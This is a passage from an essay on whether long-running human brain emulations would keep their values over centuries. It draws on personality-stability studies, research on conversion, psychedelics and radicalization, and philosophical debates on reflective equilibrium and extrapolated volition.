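Longer studies suggest that much of this apparent core does not last. If a core is permanent, correlations corrected for measurement error cannot fall below the core's share of the trait's variance. The 2021 post on Replication Index lists a 45-year study of 383 people with observed correlations of .33 for neuroticism and .26 for extraversion. Dividing these by the post's reliability estimate of about .73 gives .45 and .36. Based on the German estimates, they should be at least .67 and .74. The use of different questionnaires at the start and end of the study could explain part of the gap,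 but probably not all of it.

A core that changes very slowly would fit both results better. Suppose half of the variation keeps 99.8% of its position each year, instead of all of it, and *p* is still 0.95 for the other half. After 12 years the correlation would be .76, against .77 with a permanent core, a difference no existing study could reliably detect. After 500 years it would be .18 instead of .50. Human data can therefore show that something in people lasts for decades, but not that it would last for centuries.

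The evidence on values is thinner. The psychologist E. Lowell Kelly tested engaged couples in the 1930s and again about 20 years later on six kinds of value. Replication Index used his results to estimate how much of people's ranking on each value survives a year, assuming no permanently stable core. The estimates run from .961 for social values (love of people, in that questionnaire) to .988 for religious values. If those rates held, the correlation after a century would be .02 for love of people and .30 for religious values. The twelve-year Dutch values data imply a yearly figure of about .983, within Kelly's range. Kelly's couples were an unusual group who lived through a world war between the two tests, and two intervals per value are too few to detect a core. Even so, it is uncomfortable that love of people, the value most relevant to safety, was the least stable of the six.

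### Which causes of change an emulation would keep

Whether any of these figures apply to an emulation depends on what produces them.

Bodily ageing is the easiest cause of personality change to remove, since an emulation need not simulate failing blood vessels, menopause or dying neurons. *Genetic and Environmental Continuity in Personality Development* (Briley and Tucker-Drob, 2014) describes Robert McCrae and Paul Costa's theory that personality develops much as height does, on a biological schedule that is mostly complete by about 30. If McCrae and Costa are right, removing ageing would leave little to drive the changes people have in common, and a copy of a forty-year-old would already have been through most of the change that biology causes.

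Removing biology might also remove a source of personality stability. One twin study that Briley and Tucker-Drob cite attributed about 80% of ten-year stability in personality to genes. An emulation would inherit what genes had already built into the brain's wiring. But genes also remain active in living cells, and a model that includes neurons and synapses but no gene activity would lose whatever stability that activity provides.

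The operator mostly controls social roles. According to rival theories, people grow more responsible because employers, partners and children expect it of them, and become more stable once they settle into a job and a home. Briley and Tucker-Drob tested these ideas on 24 studies with 21,057 pairs of siblings. Genes contributed roughly the same amount to stability at every age, while the environment's contribution rose from near zero in early childhood to a moderate level in adulthood and accounted for most of the increase in stability as people grow up.

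An emulation in unfamiliar surroundings may be less stable than the adults psychologists have studied. Adults are stable partly because their surroundings are stable, and partly because they choose surroundings that reinforce their traits. Sociable people, for example, seek out sociable friends, who keep them sociable. When Fraley and Roberts removed this two-way influence from their simulation, correlations fell much faster. They also noted that their unchanging factor could lie in the environment instead of the person, and that the predicted correlations would be the same. The stable core that psychologists measure might therefore consist partly of surroundings, such as a home town or marriage, that an emulation would lose when it was copied.

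The pull towards the average may also be social. Friends and colleagues tend to object when someone becomes very callous or very reckless, and an emulation that runs a thousand times faster than everyone it knows would rarely hear them. If the pull comes from other people, isolation turns drift that would have stayed within the human range into a random walk that eventually leaves it. Retest studies don't test this directly, because nearly all their participants lived among other people.

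An operator who wants useful work from an emulation cannot simply switch off accumulated learning. Every project leaves memories and habits, some of which may change what the emulation cares about. However, years may be the wrong unit for measuring this change. In Fraley and Roberts's simulation, the ranking of people within a population never changed when there were no chance events. An emulation that spent 50 subjective years on similar office work might encounter fewer surprises than a person does in ten years, and so drift less.

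### Whether old emulations grow rigid

The economist Robin Hanson argues in *The Age of Em* (2016), a book about a society of emulated people, that a mind would age even without a body. Programmers find that software becomes harder to change the more they adapt it to particular tasks and tools, until starting again is easier than modifying it further. Hanson expects minds to become harder to change in the same way. An emulation might work productively for decades or even centuries of subjective time, but it would eventually become too inflexible to learn new jobs and would lose out to younger copies.

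Lemire (2015) disputes this claim, restating it as a general law that any software system, including an advanced intelligence, becomes less flexible and more fragile over time. Unmaintained software does lose its usefulness, because the systems around it change, but Hanson makes the stronger claim that maintenance itself damages it. The comparison with software is suggestive at best, because a program has human editors, who may not understand what earlier editors did, while a brain reorganizes itself as it learns.

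If Hanson is right, rigidity would slow value drift. If the random walk's yearly steps started at 0.2 and shrank by 1% a year as the mind became more rigid, the spread would never exceed about 1.4 standard deviations, however long the emulation ran. With constant steps, it would reach 4.5 after 500 years.

Living people's personalities show little sign of such stiffening. Roberts and DelVecchio did find that retest correlations over about seven years rose from .64 at age 30 to .74 between 50 and 70. But *Correlated personality change across time and age* (Olaru and Allemand, 2021) examined two American panels covering ages 20 to 95 and found that correlations fell with longer intervals regardless of age. That fits the plateau after age 25 reported in *Personality Stability and Change*. People may lose the ability to learn new jobs without becoming any more fixed in what they care about. If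 so, an old emulation would become less useful while its values continued to drift.

Rigidity would not necessarily preserve the original's values, either. A mind that became rigid at age 200 would keep the values it had then, including any drift up to that point. It might also apply them badly. An emulation that had settled its views on fairness before anyone could copy minds might be unable to extend them to a thousand copies of the same person, even if it still cared about fairness.

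## Sudden change through conversion, radicalization and transformative experience

Some people's values change a great deal within weeks because they join a religion or a violent group, or have a transformative experience. This happens to few people in any one year, so it barely affects the averages in panel studies. Over several centuries, though, even a rare event becomes likely, and an imitation that barely drifts from year to year could still end up with very different values after one such change.

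### How an abrupt change takes hold

*Quantum Change* (Miller and C'de Baca, 2001) compares ordinary change to drifting downstream in a canoe and abrupt change to hitting rapids. In the classic case, a crisis or striking experience upsets a person's priorities, a new goal becomes the most important, and their other goals shift to fit it. New companions who share the goal then make it hard to go back.

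Religious conversion is often gradual. Stout and Dein (2013), in *Religious conversion and self transformation*, interviewed eleven born-again Christians at a London church. A few could name the moment they converted, but most had held vague Christian beliefs for years and gradually decided to commit to them. Stout and Dein also cite research showing that converts tend to search their past for a crisis that would explain the conversion, and that their new groups encourage this. Dramatic conversions are probably the least common kind, and people remember them because they are vivid.

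The group's role is easier to observe. At the London church, clergy greeted newcomers at the door and members invited them to a short course on Christianity. Organizers then steered them towards home groups of six to ten people who met every week or two to eat, pray and discuss the Bible. Four of the eleven had come to their faith through the course.

A much larger study also suggests that company and routine matter early in conversion. *Psychological change before and after religious conversion and deconversion* (Bleidorn, Lenhausen and colleagues, 2024) used eleven waves of a Dutch panel of about 20,000 adults, 181 of whom converted to Christianity. As the converts approached conversion, they attended services and prayed more often, but their belief in God did not increase.

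### What changes in a convert

*Religious Conversion and Personality Change* (Paloutzian, Richardson and Rambo, 1999), a review of earlier research, concluded that conversion changes people's goals, values, beliefs and sense of identity but leaves their basic traits mostly unchanged. Much of the older evidence came from converts' memories of their earlier selves, so the better test is to question people before anyone knows who will convert.

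Hui, Cheung and colleagues, in *In Search of the Psychological Antecedents and Consequences of Christian Conversion*, followed 455 non-Christians in Hong Kong and Macau, 46 of whom had become Protestants three years later. They compared the converts with 92 people who were Christians throughout and 92 who never were, matched for age, sex, education and income.

The converts' Big Five traits changed no differently from those of the other two groups, but some of their values did. Benevolence rose among the converts while it fell in both other groups. Tradition also rose, and achievement fell faster than in the other groups. Conformity fell too, although Christians usually rate it higher than non-believers do. Hui and colleagues suggest that joining a religious minority in a secular city takes some willingness to resist social pressure.

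These differences were small, with group membership explaining roughly 4% to 6% of the variation in how each of these values changed. The questions about tradition were also a poor measure, because people's answers to them correlated only weakly with each other. The team did not establish that conversion caused the changes, since something else in the converts' lives might have altered both their religion and their values.

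The Dutch converts did show small declines in emotional stability, extraversion and agreeableness, which nobody had predicted. By contrast, in an earlier study that Hui and colleagues describe, converts and their acquaintances recalled what the converts had been like before conversion and reported that almost every trait had improved. The prospective studies deserve more trust, and they all found that traits change little.

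A converted emulation might therefore pass a personality test while working for a new cause. To detect this change, an operator would have to ask what the emulation was trying to achieve.

### Quantum change

Miller and C'de Baca use "quantum change" to mean a sudden, vivid and lasting transformation that may be unrelated to religion. They placed a request in a local newspaper for people who had been through one, and interviewed 55 of them, on average eleven years after the event. More than four in five said it had taken them completely by surprise. Peat (2022), in *Leaving 'bah humbug' behind*, reports that about half had been in one of the worst situations of their lives.

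The interviewers asked each person to rank 50 values as they were before and after the event. *Anatomy of a Quantum Change* (Spirituality & Health, 2012) reports that spirituality rose from the bottom third of the list to first place among men and third among women. Men gave much less weight to achievement, power, fame and adventure, and women gave much less to fitting in, safety and self-control. Miller, in *Featured Research*, adds that these people were far more alike after the experience than before it. If so, abrupt change may lead very different people to similar values.

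Not everything changed. One woman said she had been a compassionate nurse before and still was, and another person was still "hyper" and talkative. Behaviour could also lag well behind the experience. John Newton, the slave-ship captain who wrote "Amazing Grace", made several more slaving voyages after the experience that inspired the hymn.

Ten years later, the researchers questioned the original participants again, and Miller told Peat that the changes had not reversed. This is weaker evidence of permanence than it seems, because someone whose transformation had worn off after a year would have had little reason to answer the advertisement. Miller and C'de Baca say that most mystical experiences fade within hours or days, and they count only the lasting ones as quantum changes. Participants also gave the "before" rankings from memory, and people who believe they have been reborn may exaggerate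 how different they used to be.

### Beliefs before and after psychedelics

Research on psychedelic drugs such as LSD and psilocybin shows how large that exaggeration can be. In an online survey advertised as a study of belief change, 36% of respondents recalled being non-believers before a psychedelic experience, and 13% reported being non-believers afterwards. *Psychedelic Experiences Increase Mind Perception but do not Change Atheist-Believer Status* (Nayak, White and colleagues, 2024) instead surveyed 657 people before they took psilocybin and again two to three months later. The share of non-believers went from 24.4% to 25.4%.

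Other prospective results are mixed. Timmermann, Kettner and colleagues (2021), in *Psychedelics alter metaphysical beliefs*, surveyed people before and after a psychedelic ceremony. Among the 122 who completed every survey, belief that there is more to reality than the physical world rose by 0.33 standard deviations after four weeks and 0.46 after six months. The six-month rise was larger, at 0.73, among people who had never taken a psychedelic before. The team also found a shift in a trial that gave 30 depressed patients psilocybin and 29 an ordinary antidepressant, but patients could probably tell which drug they had received.

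The setting may explain part of the disagreement. Everyone in Timmermann and colleagues' survey attended a ceremony, while at most 4% of the people in Nayak and colleagues' study did, and most of those had taken psychedelics before. At the ceremonies, people who felt more emotionally in tune with the others changed their beliefs more, and the strength of this link depended on how readily they conformed to their peers. If the group causes much of the change, then a drug or a strange experience is less dangerous to an emulation that is alone than to one among committed believers.

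Both studies lost most of their participants. Nayak and colleagues started with 7,989 people, and fewer than one in twelve completed the survey on religious belief. However, *Psychedelics linked to religious disaffiliation—but not spiritual change—in large-scale study* (Dolan, 2025) describes a survey of 9,732 British and American adults that also found no effect of psychedelics on how religious or spiritual people considered themselves, at least over two months.

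After taking psilocybin, people did become more willing to say that animals, plants and fungi can have conscious experience, a belief that bears more directly on morality. The rise was largest for insects, from 0.85 to 1.38 on a scale from −3 to 3. The study had no comparison group, so part of the rise could have come from answering the same questions several times. Someone who cares about every conscious creature and comes to believe that ants are conscious may start to act very differently without any change in their underlying values.

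### Joining and leaving violent groups

Radicalization, the process by which people come to support or commit violence for a cause, has a similar structure to conversion. The evidence is poorer, because researchers rarely meet extremists before they join and mostly rely on biographies and interviews. The psychiatrist Marc Sageman collected biographies of 172 members of jihadist networks for *Understanding Terror Networks* (2004). Most had joined through friends or relatives, and few showed signs of mental illness. The people around them seem to have mattered more than an unusual personality, as with religious converts.

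People often leave such groups without abandoning their beliefs. In *Why They Leave* (2017), Mary Beth Altier and colleagues analyzed 87 autobiographical accounts by people who had been involved in terrorism. These people more often said they had left because of disillusionment with the group's actions, quarrels with its members or burnout than because they had lost faith in the cause. In *Addicted to Hate* (2017), Pete Simi and colleagues interviewed 89 former American white supremacists, many of whom still had unwanted hateful thoughts and reactions. Removing an emulation from such a group might therefore change the emulation's conduct much sooner than its values.

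New relationships can help people recover. *I Won't Let the Past Destroy Me* is a study of 25 former child soldiers in Colombia, some of whom described sudden insights that changed how they saw themselves. Others gained insight slowly through people who supported and accepted them. Some insights brought back pain the participants were not ready to face. The participants joined as children, so their experience may be a poor guide to that of adults who chose a violent cause.

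### Choosing an experience that changes the chooser

An operator might try to protect an emulation by letting it decide which experiences to have. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that people cannot make some of these decisions rationally in the usual way. In one of her examples, a person has the chance to become a vampire. All the person's friends who have done it say they love it, but that nobody can understand what it is like without trying it. Paul thinks having a first child is similar.

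According to the argument, such experiences teach you something you can learn only by having them, so beforehand you can't tell how good or bad the result would be for you. They also change your basic preferences. Even if you could foresee your new life perfectly, you would still have to decide whether to judge it by your current preferences or your future ones. In standard decision theory, you weigh each outcome by its value and its probability, on the assumption that the values don't change. Paul suggests that you can still choose rationally if you base the choice on whether you want to discover what the new life is like.

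Some philosophers reply that you don't need to know what an experience is like to know how it usually turns out. Elizabeth Harman points out that we can learn this from other people, as when parents tell us that having a child tends to be worthwhile. Richard Pettigrew treats the value of the experience as an uncertainty like any other, so a person can assign probabilities to how good it might be. His *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) proposes dealing with the change in preferences by taking a weighted average of what your past, present and future selves want. Agnes Callard argues in *Aspiration* (2018) that people often grow into new values by working towards something they only partly understand, as most of Stout and Dein's churchgoers did, and so never have to make a single uninformed choice.

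These replies handle ignorance better than the change in preferences. An emulation could get better testimony than any human, because an operator could put one copy through the experience and have it tell another copy a great deal about what the experience is like. But if the experience makes everyone who has it approve of it, approval from a hundred copies is no more reassuring than approval from one. Pettigrew's average depends on how much weight the changed self gets, and a person who fears becoming a fanatic would want to give that future self no weight.

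Paul's argument also causes trouble for the test of endorsed change, because the starting person may be unable to understand some changes fully beforehand.

The journalist Christopher Hitchens had defended waterboarding as harsh interrogation that fell short of torture. In 2008 he arranged for military veterans to waterboard him, and he stopped them within seconds. Afterwards he wrote in *Vanity Fair* that it was torture. He must already have known that waterboarding was extremely unpleasant, since interrogators used it for that reason, but he learned something from the experience that he had not learned from descriptions.

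I would call this learning rather than value drift. Hitchens already opposed torture, and the experience changed his mind about what counts as torture. He had also agreed to the test, so his earlier self had some reason to trust the result. Still, a few seconds of terror can make someone agree to things that are false, which is one of the main objections to torture for getting information. A snapshot of Hitchens from the week before would have had to decide whether his later self had seen something true or had simply been frightened, and it could not have settled this from its own experience.

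### How rare changes add up

If *h* is the chance that a person's values change abruptly in any given year, and that chance stays the same, the probability of at least one such change in *t* years is

1 − (1 − *h*)^*t*.

If a person has a 0.5% chance each year of an abrupt change in values, the chance of at least one such change is 22% over 50 years and 92% over 500. The 0.5% is only an illustration, because nobody has measured how often people's values change abruptly. Religious conversion gives a rough idea of the scale. In the Dutch panel, 181 people joined Christianity and 450 left it. If the waves were a year apart, that is about 0.3% of the panel a year, and the true rate is higher because many members will have missed some waves. In Hong Kong and Macau, 46 of 455 participants converted in three years, or 3.5% a year, but they averaged about 24 years old and the team recruited some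 of them through churches. Many of the changes in both studies were gradual or left people's values much as they were.

The 500-year figure depends heavily on the assumption of a constant rate. The table shows what happens when it changes.

| Assumption | After 50 years | After 500 years |
|---|---|---|
| Constant 0.5% a year | 22% | 92% |
| Starts at 0.5%, falls by 2% of itself each year | 15% | 22% |
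| Falls in the same way, but never below 0.1% | 15% | 46% |
| Half of people at 1%, half immune | 20% | 50% |
| Few triggers: constant 0.05% | 2.5% | 22% |
| Many triggers: constant 2% | 64% | over 99.9% |

The rate of sudden value change probably falls with age. According to research cited in *Longitudinal study of religious and spiritual transformation in adolescents* (2014), religious conversion peaks at about age 15 or 16. As with gradual drift, whether the rate stays low in a copied mind depends on why it fell. It may stay low if the cause is brain maturation, but it could rise again if the cause is that adults settle down, since the copy would lose those surroundings. The long-run result also depends on whether the rate approaches zero or levels off above it, and human lives are too short to show which.

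People may also differ in how easily they convert. Hui and colleagues tested many characteristics, and only the belief that one religion alone is true clearly predicted conversion. It multiplied the odds by about 19, though this estimate is very imprecise because the study included only 46 converts. If such differences are real, a person who reaches 80 without any abrupt change is probably resistant to it, and an operator could lower the risk of sudden change by choosing such people to copy.

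Reversals reduce the chance that an imitation has changed values at any given time. Suppose that 0.5% of unchanged people change each year and 2% of changed people go back. The share with changed values then levels off at 20%. But a given mind still has a 92% chance of going through at least one changed period in 500 years, and one such period could be enough to do serious harm. The 2% is a guess. The Dutch figures can't replace it, because most of the people who left Christianity may not have been recent converts. Researchers quoted by the British Psychological Society also warn against treating loss of faith as conversion in reverse, so someone who leaves a movement may not return to their old values.

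An imitation's surroundings could raise or lower the rate of sudden change. A fast emulation would hear of far fewer wars and political movements in each subjective year, and it would meet no recruiters unless someone let them in. But it could also face crises that no human has faced, such as learning that it is a copy or watching its family seem to stop moving. A thousand copies of one person living together would share weaknesses, so an idea that converted one could spread quickly to the rest.

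The direction of change matters as much as the rate. Nearly all the people Miller and C'de Baca interviewed thought they had changed for the better, but the researchers had made benevolence part of their definition of such changes. *Pivotal mental states* describes how similar periods of rapid change can end in a spiritual breakthrough for one person and psychosis, possibly lifelong, for another. If the yearly chance of abrupt change is a constant 0.5%, and only one such change in fifty turns a person towards violence, the chance of a violent turn is 0.01% a year, or about 5% over 500 years.

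## Whether long reflection converges or wanders

People also change their values on purpose, by thinking about them. This worries people less than sudden conversion does, because someone who thinks carefully expects to end up with better values. Some plans for advanced AI rely on that expectation. They would let an imitation of a person think about ethics for centuries, or have an AI predict what the imitation would conclude, and then act on the conclusion.

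Such plans need reflection to converge, which can mean that one mind's thinking eventually settles, that different minds (or copies of one mind with different experiences) settle on the same values, or that the starting person would accept those values. One kind of convergence doesn't guarantee another. A mind can settle firmly on values that its own copy rejects, and many copies can agree on values that would have horrified the original person.

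### Reflection as a procedure

Most moral philosophers use a procedure that comes from John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). It aims at *reflective equilibrium*, a state in which a person's judgments about particular cases agree with their general principles. *What Is Reflective Equilibrium?* (2007), a handout for a Harvard philosophy course, describes the simplest version. You start with your moral judgments and set aside unreliable ones, such as those made in anger. Then you propose principles that explain the rest. When a principle conflicts with a judgment, you revise one or the other, and repeat until no conflicts remain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes a more demanding version, in which you also weigh every principle you could plausibly adopt and the philosophical arguments for each.

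The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives an example of conflicting beliefs. Giovanni thinks it is wrong to let a child drown in order to save an expensive suit. He also thinks it is fine to buy the suit instead of donating the money to save a distant child, and that the two cases don't differ in any way that matters morally. The method requires him to give up one of these beliefs but doesn't determine which. He might decide that he owes distant children more than he thought, or that distance matters after all.

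The process stops when the person no longer feels inclined to revise anything. Norman Daniels, in an earlier encyclopedia entry also called *Reflective Equilibrium*, adds that this state need not be stable, because new considerations may come up. People usually run out of time before they have considered every argument, but an emulation with five centuries to think might repeatedly reach equilibrium, encounter a new argument and have to start revising again.

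### Reasons to expect convergence

Many moral disagreements rest on factual mistakes, which more thought and information should correct. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he wrongly believes the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B, so giving him box A would not help him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for what Fred would choose if he knew better, in this case box B.

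Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should carry out humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition*, which is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had developed further together. Extrapolation can correct people's motives as well as their factual beliefs. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve out of hatred, though he says he is protecting others and believes that hatred never justifies killing. If a Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan, then killing Steve is not part of Fred's extrapolated volition.

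The AI would act only where people's extrapolated wishes cohere, so the proposal doesn't assume that everyone would agree about everything. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later summary, suggests that nearly all humans might agree on not wanting to be turned into paperclips, even if they disagreed about other things.

Yudkowsky also described three ways an extrapolation can become less trustworthy. "Spread" measures how unpredictable the result is, "muddle" how much it contradicts itself, and "distance" how hard it would be to explain to the person as they are now. As these grow, the AI should become much more reluctant to do what the extrapolated selves want, but should still listen when they object. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks this would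 be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. If the extrapolation became too chaotic, the AI should stop or ask its programmers.

Another reason for optimism is that humans have similar brains, needs and emotions, and copies of one person are even more alike. But similar starting points may not be enough for convergence. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse compare moral reflection to a partly random walk. Two people who set off from the same spot are still close together after ten metres, but after a hundred miles even a slight difference in direction leaves them far apart. MacAskill and Moorhouse think people have done so little moral reflection that their present agreement is weak evidence of where they would end up after much more of it.

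Social surroundings can also lead similar people to different values. A commenter on *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart* suggests that people's fundamental norms leave most of their moral views open, and that competition for status within their social group determines many of those views. Two groups of copies of the same person could therefore diverge just because each group respected different opinions.

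Moral facts would give the strongest reason to expect convergence. If some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks, careful thinkers might discover this as mathematicians discover proofs. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that this would make agreement more likely, but they expect the correct view to strike most people as strange or even alien, so people might refuse to act on it or avoid learning it. An imitation that did adopt it might end up with values outside the human range because its reflection had succeeded.

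### Christiano's very long deliberation

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano turned the idea of extrapolation into a precise definition. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, borrowed a term that the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses for specifying an AI's goal indirectly, by describing a process that would find it. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* expresses such a goal as a utility function, a rule that gives each possible world *w* a score:

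*U(w)* = how good I would judge *w* to be after an idealized process of reflection

Christiano's version starts with a mathematical model of a particular person's brain, placed in a simulated environment with an unlimited computer. The person can think for as long as they like, and their eventual output determines the AI's score. The AI only has to reason about how the simulation would probably end, without running it, just as we can be fairly sure that most people would still oppose torture after long thought.

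Christiano also summarized the proposal in *formalizing value extrapolation*, a forum post that drew several objections about value drift. One commenter imagined being kidnapped and forced to spend a lifetime deciding whether to cure a man of cancer, and argued that after ten years the prisoner might be mentally ill or might give the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that the person would have enormous resources and would probably begin by creating a very pleasant place to work and a community to work with.

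If this reply is right, the outcome depends heavily on the person's first few decisions. The commenter pointed out that each choice about the environment could affect the person who makes the next choice, so small early differences might grow into large ones. Another commenter thought it far too hard for one person to keep their own values steady while also building a society whose values would stay steady. Christiano acknowledged that values could also drift because anyone who found themselves with an infinitely powerful computer would realize that their situation was hypothetical, and might then change their mind about how much hypothetical people matter.

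Christiano claimed that the proposal was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible results, but he did not consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

Christiano later sketched a version in which real people deliberate while an AI protects them. Every hour or so, people would judge who they had become and estimate how much of their value had been lost in the change. The AI's score would be the product of the fractions that remained and a final judgment of how well things turned out. If something badly corrupted the people in a single hour, that hour's fraction, and therefore the whole score, would be close to zero.

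The multiplication also lowers the score for slow losses, if people notice them. If people reported losing one millionth of their value every hour, about 42% would remain after a century and about 1% after 500 years. But nobody can detect a loss of one millionth, and people may approve of every small step, like the nurse ageing twenty years at a time. The score would then stay high no matter how far their values had moved.

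### A stopping rule that refers only to itself

Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, argues in *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* that much of the danger comes from how reflection ends. It starts from a person's original values and stops when their morality is consistent and no longer leads them to change it. Because this test doesn't compare the result with the original values, a terrible morality can pass it as easily as a good one.

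Errors also tend to make the process stop too soon. Armstrong imagines someone trying to reconcile the preservation of human cultures with individual freedom. If the person drops either value at any point, the problem becomes much easier, and the dropped value probably won't return. Someone might also become so enamoured of an imagined future that they override all their objections to it.

A commenter on Armstrong's post argues that people can lose values just because upholding them takes a lot of effort. In the commenter's example, most Westerners have stopped honouring their ancestors because it takes effort and the dead can't object, even though the practice is fairly consistent with their other values.

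Long-term drift depends heavily on whether lost values can return. Suppose an emulation starts with ten values and has a 0.1% chance each year of dropping each one. If dropped values never return, it will have about six left on average after 500 years, and the chance that it still has all ten is below 1%. If each dropped value instead has a 1% chance of returning each year, the emulation will have about nine on average, however long it runs.

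Armstrong's possible remedies include reducing errors in the process, working out most of the right values beforehand, keeping the result close to the starting point, and identifying signs of a bad outcome and avoiding them. One such sign might be that the final values are much simpler than human values. This would often mean that something had been lost, but ruling out simpler values could also block real improvements. As another commenter noted, a morality becomes simpler when it replaces separate rules for people of different races with a single set.

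Christiano's defenders can reply that the people inside a long deliberation could also notice these dangers, isolate risky experiments and check each other's work. Armstrong has answered elsewhere that they might notice too late, after changing themselves, and that we share more values with our present selves than with possible future ones. This is a good reason to set some safeguards before the deliberation begins.

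The researcher Kaj Sotala questioned whether we should be looking for an end point. No society has settled on final values, and if values are partly adaptations to circumstances, they will keep changing as circumstances do. Sotala suggested thinking about what process of change we would like rather than what final state. That may be wise advice for a society, but it is a problem for anyone who wants an answer from a reflecting emulation, because if the emulation's views never settle, the answer depends on when they ask.

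### The same arguments in a different order

Suppose an emulation values both loyalty, which means giving its friends and family priority over strangers, and impartiality, which means giving everyone equal weight. Each value has a strength of 5 points, and the two conflict whenever the emulation has to choose whom to help.

The emulation will hear two arguments. The first is that distance doesn't make a child's life matter less, and it adds 2 points to impartiality. The second is that someone who would abandon a friend for any stranger in slightly greater need was never really a friend, and it adds 2 points to loyalty. Each argument can add its points only once. If one value leads the other by 2 points, the emulation resolves the conflict by giving up the weaker one. After that, an argument for the abandoned value has no effect, because the emulation no longer cares about that value.

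| Stage | Copy that hears about distance first | Copy that hears about friendship first |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Loyalty 5, impartiality 5 | Loyalty 5, impartiality 5 |
| After one argument | Impartiality 7, loyalty given up | Loyalty 7, impartiality given up |
| After both arguments | No further change | No further change |
| After reviewing both again | No further change | No further change |

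Both copies started with the same values and heard the same arguments. Neither made a factual mistake, and both have values they no longer want to revise. Each would probably think the other had gone wrong.

A third copy that heard both arguments before resolving anything would have 7 points for each value and would keep both. The order of the arguments would also stop mattering if abandoned values could recover. The copy that heard about distance first would adopt loyalty again once the friendship argument raised it from 5 to 7. In this example, the copies end up with different values only because they resolve conflicts early and can't undo the result.

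Real reflection involves many more arguments, and ten arguments can be arranged in more than 3.6 million orders. Most of those orders might lead to similar values, but nobody knows. As *A couple of quick points about "reflective equilibrium"* points out, a person might have several possible equilibria, depending on the order in which they considered the arguments, or none. If the emulation always found the latest argument most convincing and could recover abandoned values, it might switch between loyalty and impartiality forever.

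Philosophers have also used computer models to study convergence. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) modelled a community in which every individual was certain to reach equilibrium. The community rarely converged on a small number of equilibria, even with many constraints on how individuals deliberated. Freivogel (2023) reported somewhat more encouraging results in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, where the method of reflective equilibrium increased agreement in simulations but did not lead to a unique result. Such models can't show how real people would reason over centuries, but they do show that individuals can all reach equilibrium and still disagree.

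Emulations would allow a more direct test. An operator could start a hundred instances from one snapshot, give them the same arguments in different orders, and compare their conclusions. If all the instances agreed, the operator would know that the order hardly mattered for that person, but not that the conclusion was right, because copies share blind spots. Forethought expects that advanced AI will eventually let each person run billions of reflections from different starting points.

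### The authority of a better-informed self

Some philosophers doubt that a much better-informed version of you could tell you what is good for you. In "Full Information Accounts of Well-Being" (1994), David Sobel argues that such a self would need to know what each of your possible lives is like from the inside. But some kinds of experience exclude each other. Someone who remembers living in a dozen cities can't also know what it is like to live in a village and have known nothing else. The informed self could live each life in turn and forget it before starting the next, but then it might not be able to compare them properly. Sobel also suggests that it might see your ordinary life as you would see life after severe brain damage, and conclude that you would be better off dead.

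Connie Rosati raises a related objection in "Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good" (1995). How people interpret an experience depends on their character. Vividly understanding every possible life would require abilities that no human has, and gaining them would change a person's character. It is then unclear why the changed person's reactions should determine what is good for you.

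A 500-year-old emulation would be far from fully informed, but it could have both problems to some degree. It might remember its most recent decades much better than its first century, and judge all its lives by the standards of the latest one.

Carlsmith develops these worries into a broader objection to the view that you should value whatever an idealized version of you would value. He imagines "galaxy Joe," a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirrors. Galaxy Joe says the patterns are a bit like happiness, though probably not conscious, and that he can't explain their appeal to an ordinary human. Carlsmith could instead create a world of happy puppies, which galaxy Joe thinks would be a terrible mistake. Galaxy Joe may understand something precious that Carlsmith can't, or he may have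 become something alien that used to be human.

Carlsmith thinks the idealizing view has a problem of indeterminacy, because it has no good way to decide between these descriptions. More facts may not help, because knowing everything about the world doesn't settle how to weigh conflicting values, and different ways of learning the facts might produce different galaxy Joes.

You could try to choose among ways of idealizing yourself by asking which one your ideal self would choose, but this is circular. A process that brainwashed you into wanting only paperclips could also make you approve of the process. Carlsmith's more ordinary example is a novel that contains no false claims or logical errors but reliably turns altruists into egoists. Readers who finish it think it opened their eyes, but an altruist who hasn't read it may reasonably see it as brainwashing.

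Adding more checks doesn't obviously help. Suppose your true values are whatever ten copies of you would conclude after a thousand years, with another ten copies checking every step. Carlsmith asks why there shouldn't be a hundred copies, or a billion years, or someone to check the checkers.

His last objection is that the idealizing view makes people too passive. If everyone tries to do what a wiser self would do, the wisest self has nobody to consult and must simply decide. Carlsmith concludes that reflection involves creating values as well as discovering them, and that even if all your idealized selves agreed, you could still reject their conclusion. Someone who asks an emulation to think for ten thousand years therefore gets advice, which they still have to decide whether to trust and may not be able to understand.

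The test of endorsed change avoids the circle, but the starting person could hardly apply it to a conclusion as strange as galaxy Joe's.

### Whether gut reactions keep reflection safe

In 2018, Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI safety, described moral and philosophical reflection as one of the safety mechanisms built into humans. One commenter argued the reverse, that reflection goes off course and gut reactions hold it back. For example, someone's grand theory of society might imply that they should kill a whole class of people to bring about a golden age, while they feel in their gut that killing so many people is wrong.

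Dai replied that gut reactions come from a narrow range of situations and can't be trusted outside it. Suppose you find that a computer game has accidentally evolved creatures that seem sentient, and you must decide whether you may switch it off. Your gut reactions weren't formed in situations like this. Even leaving the game running carries a risk, since it might use resources that could do much more good elsewhere. Dai agreed that reflection often goes wrong and suggested using instinct and reflection to check each other.

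Both have a point, because their examples are so different. People have long experience of violence and cruelty, so a strong feeling against mass killing should count heavily against a clever argument for it. Nobody has comparable experience of switching off sentient software or merging two copies of a person. A long-running emulation would face more and more questions like these, so its instincts would help it less often.

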